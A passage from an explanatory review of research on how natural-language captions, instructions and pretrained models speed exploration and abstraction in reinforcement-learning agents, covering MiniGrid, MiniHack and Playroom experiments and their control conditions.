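# Evidence that language priors speed up exploration and abstraction in reinforcement-learning agents

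## What does it mean for language to speed up a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It has produced strong players of board games and video games, but the agents learn slowly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) reports that they usually need millions or billions of interactions with the environment, and that what they learn often transfers poorly even to slightly different tasks. People learn a new game much faster, partly because they already know about the world, and much of that knowledge exists as text.

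A language prior is information that an agent gets from language, directly or through a pretrained model, before or alongside its own trial and error. Agents with such help often learn faster, but it is harder to explain why. Most of the tests take place in games and simulated rooms that people designed, and people wrote the text as well. An agent may gain because the text contains knowledge of objects and causes that would hold in an unfamiliar world, or because the game and the text reflect the same human habits.

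### A key, a door and a reward

DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid suite of small grid worlds, illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. A wall with a locked door splits the grid into two rooms. The agent and a key start on one side, and a green goal square lies on the other. The *state* is everything that matters about the present moment: where the agent stands, which way it faces, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. At each step the agent chooses an *action*. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) lists MiniGrid's seven actions as turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (for opening doors) and done. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards,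 where later rewards usually count somewhat less.

DoorKey gives the agent no reward for taking the key or unlocking the door. According to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent receives a reward only at the goal square, equal to r = 1 − 0.9·t/t_max, where t is the number of steps it took and t_max is the limit for one attempt, or episode. Reward that comes only after a long correct sequence of actions is called *sparse reward*. *Dynamic Subgoal-based Exploration via Bayesian Optimization* (2019) explains that an agent in this position does not start learning until it first wanders to the goal, which rarely happens. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that picking up does something only in the very few states where the agent faces the key, and that opening works in a single state, where the agent holds the key and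 the door is straight ahead.

*Exploration* means trying actions to find out what they do and where the rewards are. *Sample efficiency* is how little interaction an agent needs to reach a given performance. "Learning faster" here means better sample efficiency, not less computation, since an agent that consults a large language model may take fewer steps and still use more computation.

A common remedy for sparse reward is *intrinsic reward*, an extra training reward for novelty or for reaching self-set goals. Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, write the total as r⁺ = r + λ·rⁱ, where λ weights the intrinsic reward. In their example of how this can go wrong, an agent in the kitchen of a large house has to make an omelette, but a bonus for new places sends it through every room when it should stay and use the stove. A designer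 can instead reward the right intermediate results. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) does this for DoorKey, with 0.2 for the key, 0.4 for the door and small rewards for steps in the right direction. The designer has to know the solution to set those rewards, and language is attractive as another source of that knowledge.

### The arithmetic of subgoals

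A *subgoal* is an intermediate result that earns the agent a reward or that someone directs it to reach. Its value is easiest to see in a chain of states where one action leads forward, any mistake ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the end. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls this a combination lock. The chance of reaching the end by choosing actions at random shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain.

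If an agent has A = 4 actions and only one sequence of n = 12 steps reaches the goal, a random try succeeds with probability 1/4¹², so the agent needs 4¹² = 16,777,216 tries on average. With k = 3 subgoals at steps 4, 8 and 12, the last being the goal itself, each stage requires an exact sequence of four steps, which takes 4⁴ = 256 random tries on average. If the agent can return to each subgoal once it has found it, the tries for each stage add up instead of multiplying, for an average total of 3 × 256 = 768. In general, k evenly spaced subgoals reduce the average number of tries from A^n to k·A^(n/k). Counted in single actions, the total falls from about 201 million to 6,144, even if the agent has to replay the known steps from the start on every try.

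Nearly all of this speedup depends on the agent remembering the segments it has found. An agent that forgot the first segment while searching for the second would have to get all three right in one try, and the probability of that is (1/256)³, or 1 in 16,777,216 again. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022) makes the same point about a random walk, where forcing the walk to pass through a subgoal can never reduce the expected number of steps and may increase it.

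The saving also depends on how the subgoals are spaced. Subgoals at steps 1, 2 and 12 leave a gap of ten steps, and the total is 4 + 4 + 4¹⁰ = 1,048,584 tries. The agent also needs a way to detect that it has reached a subgoal, such as a line of code or a caption. And the formula assumes blind search for a single correct sequence, which is harder than DoorKey, where many routes lead to the key and a wasted turn does no lasting harm. The 22,000-fold saving therefore illustrates the mechanism but is a poor forecast of experimental results.

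Measured gains are smaller but still large. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a 9×9 grid where locked doors blocked each of three routes to the goal. One group received 10 points only for reaching the goal, while the other also received 2 points for each key and each door. After 40 episodes, 90 of 100 runs with the extra rewards reached the goal, compared with 3 of 100 without them. After 160 episodes, all 100 runs with the extra rewards reached it, compared with 74 without them. Even with four times as many episodes, then, agents without subgoal rewards succeeded less often than the other group had after 40. The experiment used no language, and the researchers wrote the rewards themselves.

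Their theory counts sweeps of value iteration rather than random tries. Value iteration is a planning procedure that uses the known rules of the environment and passes information about reward back one step per sweep. The number of sweeps equals the distance to the goal without subgoals, and the longest gap between neighbouring subgoals with them. In their worked example, subgoals reduce it from 8 to 3. The proof requires a deterministic world and subgoals that the agent must pass in a fixed order, each at most once per episode. Where several routes exist, even correct subgoals can lead agents to take a longer one. In a four-door version, agents with a final reward of 10 settled on a 24-step route that collected more keys and doors, when a 12-step route was available.

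### When one subgoal is wrong

If the second of the three subgoals is wrong and the agent ignores it, the agent searches four steps and then eight, which takes 256 + 65,536 = 65,792 tries. That is 86 times as many as with three correct subgoals, but still 255 times fewer than with blind search.

An agent that follows the bad suggestion can do slightly worse than one with no help at all. Suppose the false subgoal is four steps off the correct path and only one exact sequence leads back. The agent spends 256 tries reaching the first subgoal and 256 reaching the false one. It then needs an exact sequence of twelve steps to reach the goal, four back to the path and eight forward, which brings the total to 16,777,728 tries. If there is no way back from the false subgoal, the agent never reaches the goal.

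*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) shows this in a simulated set of connected rooms. An agent with ready-made routines for walking to the doorways learned the shortest path much sooner than an agent with no routines. An agent whose routines led into the corners learned much more slowly than either. Badly placed rewards can also hurt learning. When Zhai and colleagues rewarded a Pacman agent for each food pellet, it won 98.4% of games after 2,500 training episodes. When they also rewarded it for every step it survived, it dodged the ghost instead of eating and won 12.9%.

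Language models make errors of this type. *STO-RL* (2026) includes a model's maze plan whose third subtask, moving to the upper right area, leads to a dead end. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) used good and bad advice written by hand to imitate the range seen from language models. On two easy tasks, the bad advice only delayed learning. On a task where the agent had to unlock a door and fetch an object behind it, agents with bad advice had returns near zero for the first half million steps and then levelled off near 0.1, while those with better advice started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

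### Four ways for language to reach the agent

Luketina and colleagues distinguished language-conditional from language-assisted learning, and *Select-to-Act* (2026) still uses this distinction. In language-conditional learning, the text is part of the task, as when the agent must carry out a command. In language-assisted learning, the text helps, but the agent could solve the task without it. Language can speed up learning in four ways, which can occur in either setting.

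Captions can be used to measure novelty. An *annotator*, a program or model that describes the agent's current situation in text, emits a message such as "pick up the key" when the agent does so. The agent earns intrinsic reward for messages it has rarely encountered, instead of or in addition to a bonus for reaching new positions on the grid. The text is needed only during training, and nobody has to tell the agent which messages matter. In the MiniGrid tasks of Mu and colleagues, 6 to 12 of the 652 possible messages were necessary for success.

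An instruction names a goal or a course of action, such as "go to the door on the far side of the room". The agent's policy takes the instruction and the state as input, and a program or a learned model checks whether the agent has followed the instruction. A series of instructions serves as a list of subgoals.

Explanations and manuals describe how the world works, and the agent must work out what follows. Luketina and colleagues cite an agent that learned to use the manual of the strategy game Civilization II, and another that read notes such as "an enemy who chases you" about the creatures in a simple game. The agent has to find the relevant sentence and connect its words to what it observes, a problem known as grounding.

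Advice from a pretrained model differs in that much of the model's training text was written before the environment existed. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups the uses of these models into processing information, designing rewards, making decisions, and generating simulations or explanations. The model may propose subgoals. In *Words as Beacons* (2024), for example, a language model takes a MiniGrid level as input and outputs the key and its position as the first thing to reach. A model may also assign probabilities to the agent's next actions, so that the agent searches the plausible ones first. According to *LaGO* (2026), such action priors can improve learning efficiency, but earlier versions worked only with text actions or a small set of discrete actions.

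### Where a gain can come from, and how to tell

An agent might learn DoorKey in a tenth of the steps when it is given captions. It could do so without understanding the words, because any consistent label would help it group states. The caption "Pick up the key" accompanies hundreds of states that differ in layout and position, so it puts them into one class that matters for the task. This is *abstraction*, which means treating many detailed situations or action sequences as one because they matter in the same way.

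The gain might instead come from *structural knowledge*, meaning knowledge of objects, relations, causes and task composition that stays useful when names and appearances change. It might also come from *convention match*, meaning that the environment's rules and names agree with what people who write text would expect. Or the agent with language may simply have received information that the baseline agent never had. Five controls help separate these possibilities.

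| Control | What changes in the key-and-door task | What the result indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier control | "Pick up the key" becomes "17", every time it occurs | A gain that survives came from grouping situations |
| Shuffled control | The message occurs as often as before, but in the wrong situations | A gain that disappears depended on correct grouping |
| Renaming test | The key becomes a "dax" and the door a "blicket"; a dax still opens a blicket | A gain that survives fits structural knowledge; a loss shows reliance on familiar names |
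| Misleading-name test | The object called "key" is useless and the one called "rock" opens the door | Learning slower than without language exposes convention match |
| Baseline given the same text | The baseline also receives the messages as input | A gain that disappears came from extra information |

None of these gives an answer without interpretation. The identifier control removes the meaning of the words but keeps the choices of whoever built the annotator, who decided that taking a key deserves a message and stepping onto the third tile does not. The way events are grouped can still carry human knowledge. When Mu and colleagues ran this control in 2022, codes did about as well as words for one of their two methods, but the codes kept any such knowledge in the grouping.

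A loss under renaming is also ambiguous. The agent's knowledge may have been only about the word "key" and its usual role, or the agent may have the general idea that a barrier can need a tool but be unable to tell which object is the tool before trying a few. The agent's behavior after its first success helps to decide between these explanations. An agent with the general idea should look for a dax as soon as it meets the next blicket, while an agent without it would need many repetitions.

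The choice of baseline deserves the same suspicion. Mu and colleagues objected that earlier work often compared language methods with plain reinforcement learning, and so credited language with gains that any exploration bonus would bring. They compared their own methods with the same exploration methods without language. In MiniHack, a set of tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack, their baseline agents already received the game's messages as input.

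### Why "keys open doors" is hard to classify

The sentence seems to be structural knowledge, since it states a causal relation that holds in any house. It also reflects a habit of game designers, who put a key in front of a locked door because players will know what to do with it. Luketina and colleagues include both in their diagram of language sources, without remarking on the overlap. The diagram places keys and locks in general text about the world, and places a key again in task-specific text, where it "opens a door of the same color as the key".

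Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the most widely useful concepts are those of everyday common sense, such as object, path, obstacle and container, and that language "pre-packages abstraction" for a child learning them. Their example is a five-year-old who has formed the concept of a journey from trips to nursery and the shops. When she plays a computer game about a magic ring in a distant castle, she knows to look for transport and thinks of riding the unicorn. The concept is general, but it works on the unicorn only if the game's designer also thinks of quests as journeys and unicorns as things to ride.

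The same doubt applies to agreement between models and people. *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (2024) found that language models could break a NetHack task into subgoals that matched the ones people had identified. A model could do this because it understood the task or because it had absorbed how people usually play such games.

The idea that a red key opens a red door combines three kinds of knowledge. The first is that some barriers open only with a tool fetched from elsewhere, which is a fact about task structure and could be true even in a world without locks. The second is that the tool is a small portable object called a key, which is a fact about human artefacts. The third is that the key's colour matches the door's, which is mostly a game convention to help players, since colour doesn't determine which lock a real key opens. An agent that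 starts by carrying the red key to the red door may be using all three, and its learning curve in an ordinary key-and-door game will look the same whichever of them sped up its learning.

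## Does the meaning of the words matter, or only how they group situations?

A novelty bonus depends on what the program counts as new. Suppose an agent in a simulated house holds a rubber duck beside a bed and takes one step to the left. Nearly every pixel of its camera image changes, but the caption "holding a duck, bed in view" stays the same. If the agent then drops the duck, the image barely changes but the caption does.

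A common novelty bonus in small worlds is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has met a situation. If the program counts images, each one is still new after a hundred steps around the bed, so another step and dropping the duck both earn the full bonus of 1. If it counts captions, another step earns about 0.1, while dropping the duck still earns 1. Counting captions therefore rewards the agent more for doing things with objects than for finding new viewpoints.

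In 2022, two studies tested whether any label shared by the same situations would work as well as meaningful words. Mu and colleagues removed the words but kept the situations grouped as before. Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, instead broke up the groups while keeping the words.

### L-AMIGo: a teacher that sets goals in words

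Mu and colleagues added language to two existing exploration methods, AMIGo and NovelD. AMIGo trains two networks together. One, the teacher, proposes goals, and the other, the student, acts in the environment and earns an intrinsic reward of 1 for each goal it reaches. In the original method, a goal is a position on the grid. In the language version, L-AMIGo, a goal is a message such as "open the red door", and the student reaches it when the annotator emits that message. Training repeats the following steps:

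1. The teacher takes the current situation as input and picks a goal from the messages that the student has triggered so far. This list starts empty and grows during training.
2. The student tries to reach the goal, which it receives as an extra input. If it succeeds before the episode ends, it gets another goal.
3. The teacher earns +0.7 if the student needed more than a threshold number of steps, t\*, and −0.3 if the student got there sooner or never. It also earns the task's own reward whenever the student does.
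4. After the student has completed ten goals in a row at the current threshold, t\* rises by 1. In MiniGrid it starts at 7 and can reach 100.

The teacher does best by setting goals that are difficult but possible for the student, and the rising threshold makes these goals harder over time. Some messages can't be triggered in a given episode, for example because they mention a red door and there isn't one. L-AMIGo therefore includes a grounding network, which estimates from the starting state which messages the student could trigger. Removing this network made training much less stable in MiniGrid but made no difference in MiniHack, probably because the objects there vary less between episodes.

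In one MiniGrid task, where the agent must fetch a ball from a locked room, the teacher began with "open the door", moved on to doors of particular colours and then to the key, and ended with the ball. In MiniHack's Wand of Death task, the agent has to find a wand, pick it up and zap a minotaur with it. The teacher took a less direct path there, proposing first finding staircases and slings, then throwing stones at the minotaur, which doesn't work, and only later using the wand.

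### L-NovelD: a bonus for new messages

NovelD rewards an agent for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one. L-NovelD adds the same kind of bonus for messages:

NovelD_ℓ = max(N(ℓ_t) − α·N(ℓ_{t−1}), 0) · 1[N_e(ℓ_t) = 1]

Here N(ℓ_t) is the novelty of the current message, N(ℓ_{t−1}) that of the previous one, and α a weight. The last factor equals 1 if the message is occurring for the first time in the episode and 0 otherwise. The full intrinsic reward is

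rⁱ = NovelD_s + λ_ℓ · NovelD_ℓ

where NovelD_s is the original bonus for new states and λ_ℓ sets the weight of the language part. With α = 1, an agent that goes from a message of novelty 0.2 to one of novelty 0.9 earns a message bonus of 0.7. If it goes back and repeats the transition in the same episode, it earns nothing.

The worlds in these tests are too large for exact counts, so L-NovelD estimates novelty with a method from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). A network with fixed random weights turns each input into a list of numbers, and a second network trains on the agent's experience to reproduce that list. The second network's error is small for inputs like those it has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones, so L-NovelD uses that error as the novelty N. It uses one pair of networks for states and another for messages.

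The state bonus is still necessary because messages can be far apart, and the agent needs a reward for exploring until it triggers one. Agents with only the message bonus did worse in both MiniGrid and MiniHack.

### How much the captions helped

Mu and colleagues tested the methods on six MiniGrid tasks and seven MiniHack tasks, with five runs per method and task. They measured agents' reward at the end of a fixed amount of training and averaged the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of extreme results. L-AMIGo reached 0.84, 47% higher than AMIGo's 0.57, and L-NovelD reached 0.76, 85% higher than NovelD's 0.41. These percentages measure final performance, not learning speed. The area under the learning curve, which also reflects speed, showed a similar pattern.

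Agents given a fixed reward for every message did worse than agents with no intrinsic reward, because they kept triggering the easiest messages, for example by walking into the nearest wall in MiniHack. An agent in the Wand of Death tasks sees about 60 different messages, and only 5 to 10 of them are necessary for success. Language helped only when combined with a rule that makes easy messages lose their value, such as L-AMIGo's threshold or L-NovelD's novelty term.

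The gains tended to be larger in larger environments. On three versions of the ball-fetching task, from smallest to largest, NovelD scored 0.88, 0.07 and 0.00, while L-NovelD scored 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. The number of possible states grows with the map, but the number of messages hardly changes, so counting messages stays useful on larger maps.

The pattern has exceptions. AMIGo without language still reached 0.92 on the largest of these maps, which left L-AMIGo almost no room to improve. In the hard version of Wand of Death, L-AMIGo scored 0.85 and AMIGo scored 0, but L-AMIGo's confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.90, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. On the hardest task, a series of locked rooms with monsters and walls of lava, all four methods scored close to zero.

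### Replacing messages with codes

Mu and colleagues ran a control that replaced each sentence with a number, so "go to the red door" became 1, "go to the blue door" became 2, and so on. L-NovelD showed no significant difference between numbers and sentences. This makes sense given its formula, because the bonus depends mainly on how rare a message is, and a number can be as rare as the sentence it replaces.

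L-AMIGo scored 0.20 higher with real wording than with codes, a relative gain of 32%. Mu and colleagues still describe the codes as competitive, and conclude that the main benefit of language in these tasks is to abstract over states.

That conclusion is easier to accept for L-NovelD than for L-AMIGo. L-AMIGo scored 0.84, and the coded version scored 0.20 lower, at about 0.64. AMIGo with grid positions scored 0.57, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.66. Without the words, L-AMIGo therefore lost about three quarters of its gain over AMIGo, and the remaining gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

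The likely reason is that L-AMIGo's networks have to use the content of a goal. A student that has learned to "go to the red door" can apply most of what it learned to "go to the yellow door", since the two sentences differ in only one word. Codes such as "goal 1" and "goal 2" have no such connection, so the student has to learn each goal separately, and the teacher has to do the same for each goal's difficulty.

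This benefit comes from the same words recurring across sentences. The networks learned to process the messages from scratch, and Mu and colleagues left pretrained language models to future work. If "door" became "blicket" in every message, a network with no prior knowledge of either word would find the same regularities and should learn about as well. The researchers did not run this test, but the reasoning suggests that the 32% measures the value of systematic naming and is not evidence that the agent benefited from prior knowledge of keys and doors.

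*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that the grouping that worked depended on the task. NovelD gives its bonus only for the first visit to a state in each episode, so it needs a rule for when two observations count as the same. MiniHack's observations include a step counter, so no two ever match, and standard NovelD failed completely on both tasks in the comparison. When NovelD compared only the game's messages, the agent solved the Freeze task but failed at MultiRoom, where it has to cross a series of rooms. Comparing only the agent's position reversed these results.

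That first-visit check only tests whether two messages are identical, so their wording doesn't matter. Messages were also the wrong way to group situations in MultiRoom, where the important differences are in location. Henaff and colleagues then developed a method that learns which features matter by predicting the agent's actions from pairs of consecutive observations. It set a new best result on 16 MiniHack tasks, so agents can also learn useful groupings from their own experience.

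### Shuffling the captions

Tam and colleagues used three-dimensional worlds in which the agent receives camera images. Playroom is a randomly generated house with furniture and toys. The agent has to lift an object, put an object on a bed or tray, or search several rooms for a teddy bear or rubber duck. The annotator is a program that reads the simulator's internal state and writes a caption. The captions affect only the intrinsic reward, and the policy never receives them.

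The researchers first compared random network distillation on images with the same method on captions. The caption version learned the lifting task 33% faster and had solved the putting task by about the time the image version began to improve. As in L-NovelD, the networks that processed the captions started with random weights, so knowledge of English cannot explain the difference.

One test of whether the particular grouping mattered trained an extra network to write the annotator's caption from the camera image. The intrinsic reward is −log p(caption | image), which is large when the network assigns that caption a low probability. The reward for a scene falls as the network learns to caption it through repeated experience.

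The researchers built the shuffled control in three steps:

1. A fixed random network turns each image into a single number.
2. The program divides the number line into intervals, one for each caption.
3. It assigns the captions to the intervals at random, and sets the width of each interval so that its caption occurs as often as before.

If 5% of the original captions were "You can see a bed", that caption's interval covers 5% of the images. Images now share a label because the random network gives them similar numbers, not because they show similar situations.

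The agent with correct captions did better on all three tasks than the agent with shuffled captions. The agent with shuffled captions still learned lifting faster than the agent with image novelty, but it failed at putting and finding. Apparently, having fewer categories was enough to help on the easiest task, but the harder tasks required the right categories.

The matching is imperfect because Tam and colleagues measured caption frequencies on the experience of an agent trained with correct captions, and an agent that behaves differently will encounter the shuffled captions in different proportions. On the finding task, the shuffled agent also used the same settings as the agent with correct captions, while on the other tasks it had its own settings. Poor tuning might therefore explain part of its failure at finding, but is a less likely explanation for its failure at putting.

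### Why codes work when shuffled captions fail

One control removes the meaning of the messages and barely hurts L-NovelD, while the other ruins exploration even though it keeps real captions. An example with four views of a rubber duck shows why these results are consistent. The shuffled column is based on the assumption that the random network responds mostly to the background.

| View | Caption | Code | Shuffled caption |
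|---|---|---|---|
| Duck in hand, beside the bed | Holding a duck | 17 | Holding a duck |
| Duck in hand, beside the bath | Holding a duck | 17 | Looking at a duck |
| Duck on the floor, beside the bed | Looking at a duck | 42 | Holding a duck |
| Duck on the floor, beside the bath | Looking at a duck | 42 | Looking at a duck |

Each label occurs twice in every version. With captions or codes, picking up the duck for the first time produces a new label wherever the agent is standing. With shuffled captions, an agent that has looked at the duck beside the bed and beside the bath has already seen both labels, so it gains nothing by picking the duck up.

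The results agree if captions help mostly by grouping situations, which codes preserve and shuffling destroys. But the agreement is indirect, because Mu and colleagues did not shuffle their messages, Tam and colleagues did not replace theirs with codes, and the two papers used different worlds and learning methods. Neither control separates a grouping that reflects how the world works from one that reflects what people find worth mentioning.

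Human judgement shaped these groupings. Mu and colleagues edited the MiniHack messages to stop the list from growing without limit. They replaced all numbers with a placeholder, so that two flint stones and three flint stones produced the same message. They also removed the arbitrary names of items and pets, replaced more than 30 kinds of wand with one, and capped the list at 100 messages per environment. These choices are sensible for the tasks, and they all remained in the coded version.

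### Is a perfect annotator an unfair advantage?

The annotators in MiniGrid and Playroom have access to the true state of the simulation and never make mistakes. One could object that an agent trained with their messages has privileged information, so a baseline without them was bound to do worse. This objection applies less to MiniHack, where the messages are part of the game and human players see them too.

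Mu and colleagues tested this by giving the MiniGrid agents the messages as part of their input, as the MiniHack agents already had. All the methods improved, and the baselines improved most. Across the 13 tasks, L-AMIGo's advantage fell from 47% to 23% and L-NovelD's from 85% to 46%. In absolute terms, the gaps shrank from 0.27 to 0.16 and from 0.35 to 0.24, so about 30% to 40% of the original gains came from information the baselines had lacked.

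In MiniGrid alone, AMIGo rose from 0.62 to 0.88. This was almost level with L-AMIGo's 0.90, though L-AMIGo still learned faster or more reliably on some tasks. NovelD rose from 0.51 to 0.75 but stayed below L-NovelD's 0.90. Nearly all of that gap came from the largest ball-fetching map, where NovelD with text scored 0.01 and L-NovelD scored 0.89. An agent that received the text but had no intrinsic reward nearly solved the smallest of these maps and failed on the harder tasks. Access to the messages therefore helped by itself, but it didn't replace using them to direct exploration.

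This is a good answer to the objection that the comparison was unfair, but it doesn't show that the method would work with a worse annotator, because the improved baselines received the same error-free text.

### Exploring without an annotator

Tam and colleagues addressed that second problem with pretrained image encoders, so the agent needs no captions from the environment. One encoder came from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, and others came from similar models. These encoders turn each image into a list of numbers, and images that people would describe similarly tend to get similar lists.

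They used these encoders in Never Give Up, a method that stores representations of the situations the agent has met during the current episode and gives a larger intrinsic reward for situations far from their nearest neighbours in this memory. In the original method, the representations come from a network that learns to predict the agent's actions. Agents with language-trained representations needed 50 to 70% less training on the lifting and putting tasks and 18 to 38% less on the finding task, depending on the encoder. In Playroom, encoders that received only images helped about as much as encoders that received the annotator's captions.

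The second world, City, had no task. The researchers rewarded agents only for novelty and counted how many of the 1,024 map squares each agent visited in an episode. Some squares were unreachable.

| What novelty was based on | Squares visited |
|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 60 |
| Features learned by predicting actions | 83 |
| Encoder trained on ImageNet categories | 111 |
| Image encoders trained on captions | 153–162 |
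| Text encoders applied to the annotator's captions | 225–241 |
| The agent's true position | 346–539 |

Coverage was about twice the baseline with image encoders and almost three times the baseline with perfect captions. The annotator gave a clear advantage in City, unlike in Playroom. Agents with direct access to their position did best, which is unsurprising because the score measured positions. Language was a good general-purpose way to group situations here, but a grouping designed for the task worked better.

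The ImageNet row is a control for pretraining on images in general. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by object category, and an encoder trained on it learns to name the main object in a picture. In Playroom, this encoder helped somewhat with lifting and putting, which involve individual objects, but hurt exploration on the finding task, where the agent has to search cluttered rooms. Tam and colleagues attribute the difference to captions, which can describe several objects at once.

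That explanation is plausible, but the encoders had also learned from different sets of pictures, and ImageNet's categories are human words too. The comparison favours training on whole descriptions over training on single labels, but it doesn't show how well training without any human labels would work. Another control rules out pretraining alone as the explanation. When the researchers reused a fully trained agent's action-predicting network in a new agent and kept it fixed, the new agent learned no faster than the ordinary baseline, and possibly more slowly.

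*Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Karkus and colleagues, 2022) also uses CLIP, without further training on the task, to compute an intrinsic reward. It reports better results than the leading methods in procedurally generated environments with sparse reward. So the gains do not depend on a program that reads the simulator's state.

The groupings still come from people, through the pictures they took and the captions they wrote. Such groupings suit a house full of beds and teddy bears. Tam and colleagues expected larger benefits in photorealistic worlds, and suggested training the encoder further for worlds unlike its original data, such as Atari games. Their results are good evidence that human categories help an agent explore familiar surroundings, but much weaker evidence about surroundings where those categories might not fit.

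### Errors and paraphrases in learned captions

Models that write explicit captions make mistakes that programmatic annotators do not. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), which rewards agents for reaching goals that a language model suggests, tested a learned captioner in the survival game Crafter. The resulting reward missed 11% of the agent's achievements on average, and always missed one of them, chopping grass. It also often credited the agent with things the agent had not done. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that when vision-language models rewarded agents for following instructions, such false credit was more common than missed achievements and potentially more harmful.

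Some of these errors should do less harm with a novelty bonus than with a fixed reward, because a repeated mistake stops being new. A novelty bonus would be more vulnerable to a captioner that describes the same scene differently each time, because the agent could earn the bonus without doing anything new.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the identifier control or the shuffled control with learned captions or current models. Related experiments have mostly tested other things. *SENSEI* (2025) trains a reward from a vision-language model's judgements about which images are more interesting. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) gives a vision-language agent a curiosity reward, then removes parts of the method and varies the reward's weight. *ScreenExplorer* (2025) is somewhat closer to these controls. It trains a vision-language model to explore graphical user interfaces,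 and the agent still explored effectively when its rewards came from text alone. But that comparison removed the visual rewards and left the wording intact, so replacing the words with codes might have worked equally well.

The 2022 result for codes may not carry over to annotations written by a language model. A programmatic annotator always uses the same string for the same event, but a language model might write "go to the door" once, "approach the door" the next time and "arrive at the door" after that. If the program gives each string its own code, it splits one situation into three and loses the grouping that made the codes useful. It would then need some measure of meaning to group them again. Mu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. L-AMIGo requires the student to trigger the exact message that the teacher chose, so it cannot handle the full NetHack game, where the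 list of messages is unbounded and many goals are redundant.

*ExTra* (2026) offers a loose parallel from training language models to solve reasoning problems. It compares two bonuses, one for answers with unusual four-token sequences and one for answers far apart in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The embedding bonus gave a success rate 1.0 percentage point higher with one attempt per problem and 5.0 points higher with sixteen. The paper's explanation is that paraphrases of the same solution can look new when only their wording is compared. The experiment has no agent exploring a world, so it supports the concern about paraphrases only indirectly.

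Some systems use the meaning of text at one stage and then treat the text only as an identifier. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), a language model labels NetHack messages as helpful or unhelpful for progress. The simplest version stores each label under the message's exact text and looks it up whenever that text appears again. A message without a label gets no reward, even if it differs by only one word from a message the model judged helpful. Another version trains a classifier on the labels so that similar messages can receive the same reward. Both versions rely on the game to supply the messages.

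## Do instructions give agents skills they can reuse?

An instruction specifies what the agent should bring about, whereas a caption describes what has already happened. L-AMIGo's student also received its goals in words, but they served mainly to widen its exploration. Other agents use instructions as steps in longer tasks. This helps if the skill learned from "go to the red ball" is useful in another task, and it helps more if an agent with that skill needs little practice to go to a red key.

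Four studies from 2019 to 2021 tested whether instructions give agents reusable skills. Their networks learned the language of the instructions from scratch, without a pretrained language model, so the results concern what a grammar contributes without knowledge learned from other text.

### Choosing sentences instead of movements

In a two-level agent, a low-level policy chooses movements based on an instruction and the current state. A high-level policy treats each instruction as a single action. It picks one, lets the low-level policy work on it for several steps, and then picks the next based on the result.

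On a table with five coloured balls, an agent that can push any ball in any of eight directions has 40 possible actions. If arranging the balls takes ten pushes, a single-level agent faces 40¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10 quadrillion. A high-level policy with 80 instructions, each lasting five pushes, has twice as many options at each decision but makes only two decisions, so it faces 80² = 6,400 sequences.

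The comparison somewhat overstates the two-level agent's advantage. Many different push sequences lead to the same arrangement, so neither search is as long as these counts suggest. The two-level agent's shorter search also requires that some pair of instructions solves the task and that the low-level policy can already carry them out. The agent needs earlier practice to learn those skills, which is more worthwhile if several tasks can use them.

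### Learning from instructions the agent fulfilled by accident

These numbers come from Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They simulate a table with a physics engine and phrase each instruction as a question, such as whether there is a cyan ball behind the green one. The agent fulfils the instruction by making the answer yes. A program checks the answer against the simulator's record of where each object is.

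Jiang and colleagues trained the low-level policy first. It received a reward of 1 when a push changed the answer from no to yes, and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent rarely gets a reward this way, so they added a step called hindsight instruction relabeling. Suppose the instruction is to get the red ball to the left of the blue one, and the agent instead knocks the cyan ball behind the green one. That push still demonstrates how to follow a different instruction. The program lists every statement that the push made true, and the learning algorithm stores the push again under each matching instruction with a reward of 1. It also credits earlier pushes with instructions fulfilled later in the episode, multiplying the reward by 0.9 for each step between them, so a push three steps earlier gets 0.73. Without relabeling, the low-level policy did much worse.

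They then kept this low-level policy fixed and, for each of three tasks, trained a high-level policy to choose among 80 instructions. In the first task, the agent had to satisfy ten conditions on the balls' relative positions. In the second, it had to line the balls up by colour, and in the third, it had to gather four balls around a fifth. The agent got a reward only when every condition held.

The two-level agent solved all three tasks, and it learned them faster than a single-level agent even counting the steps spent training the low-level policy. The single-level agent solved two of the tasks when given the balls' positions, but made no progress from images. Two hierarchical methods without language also failed. One set its goals as target positions, and the other had to discover its own skills from the task reward alone. Jiang and colleagues call the second failure unsurprising because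 that method had no language supervision. The comparison therefore shows that ready-made, labelled skills are useful, but provides little evidence about whether the labels have to be sentences.

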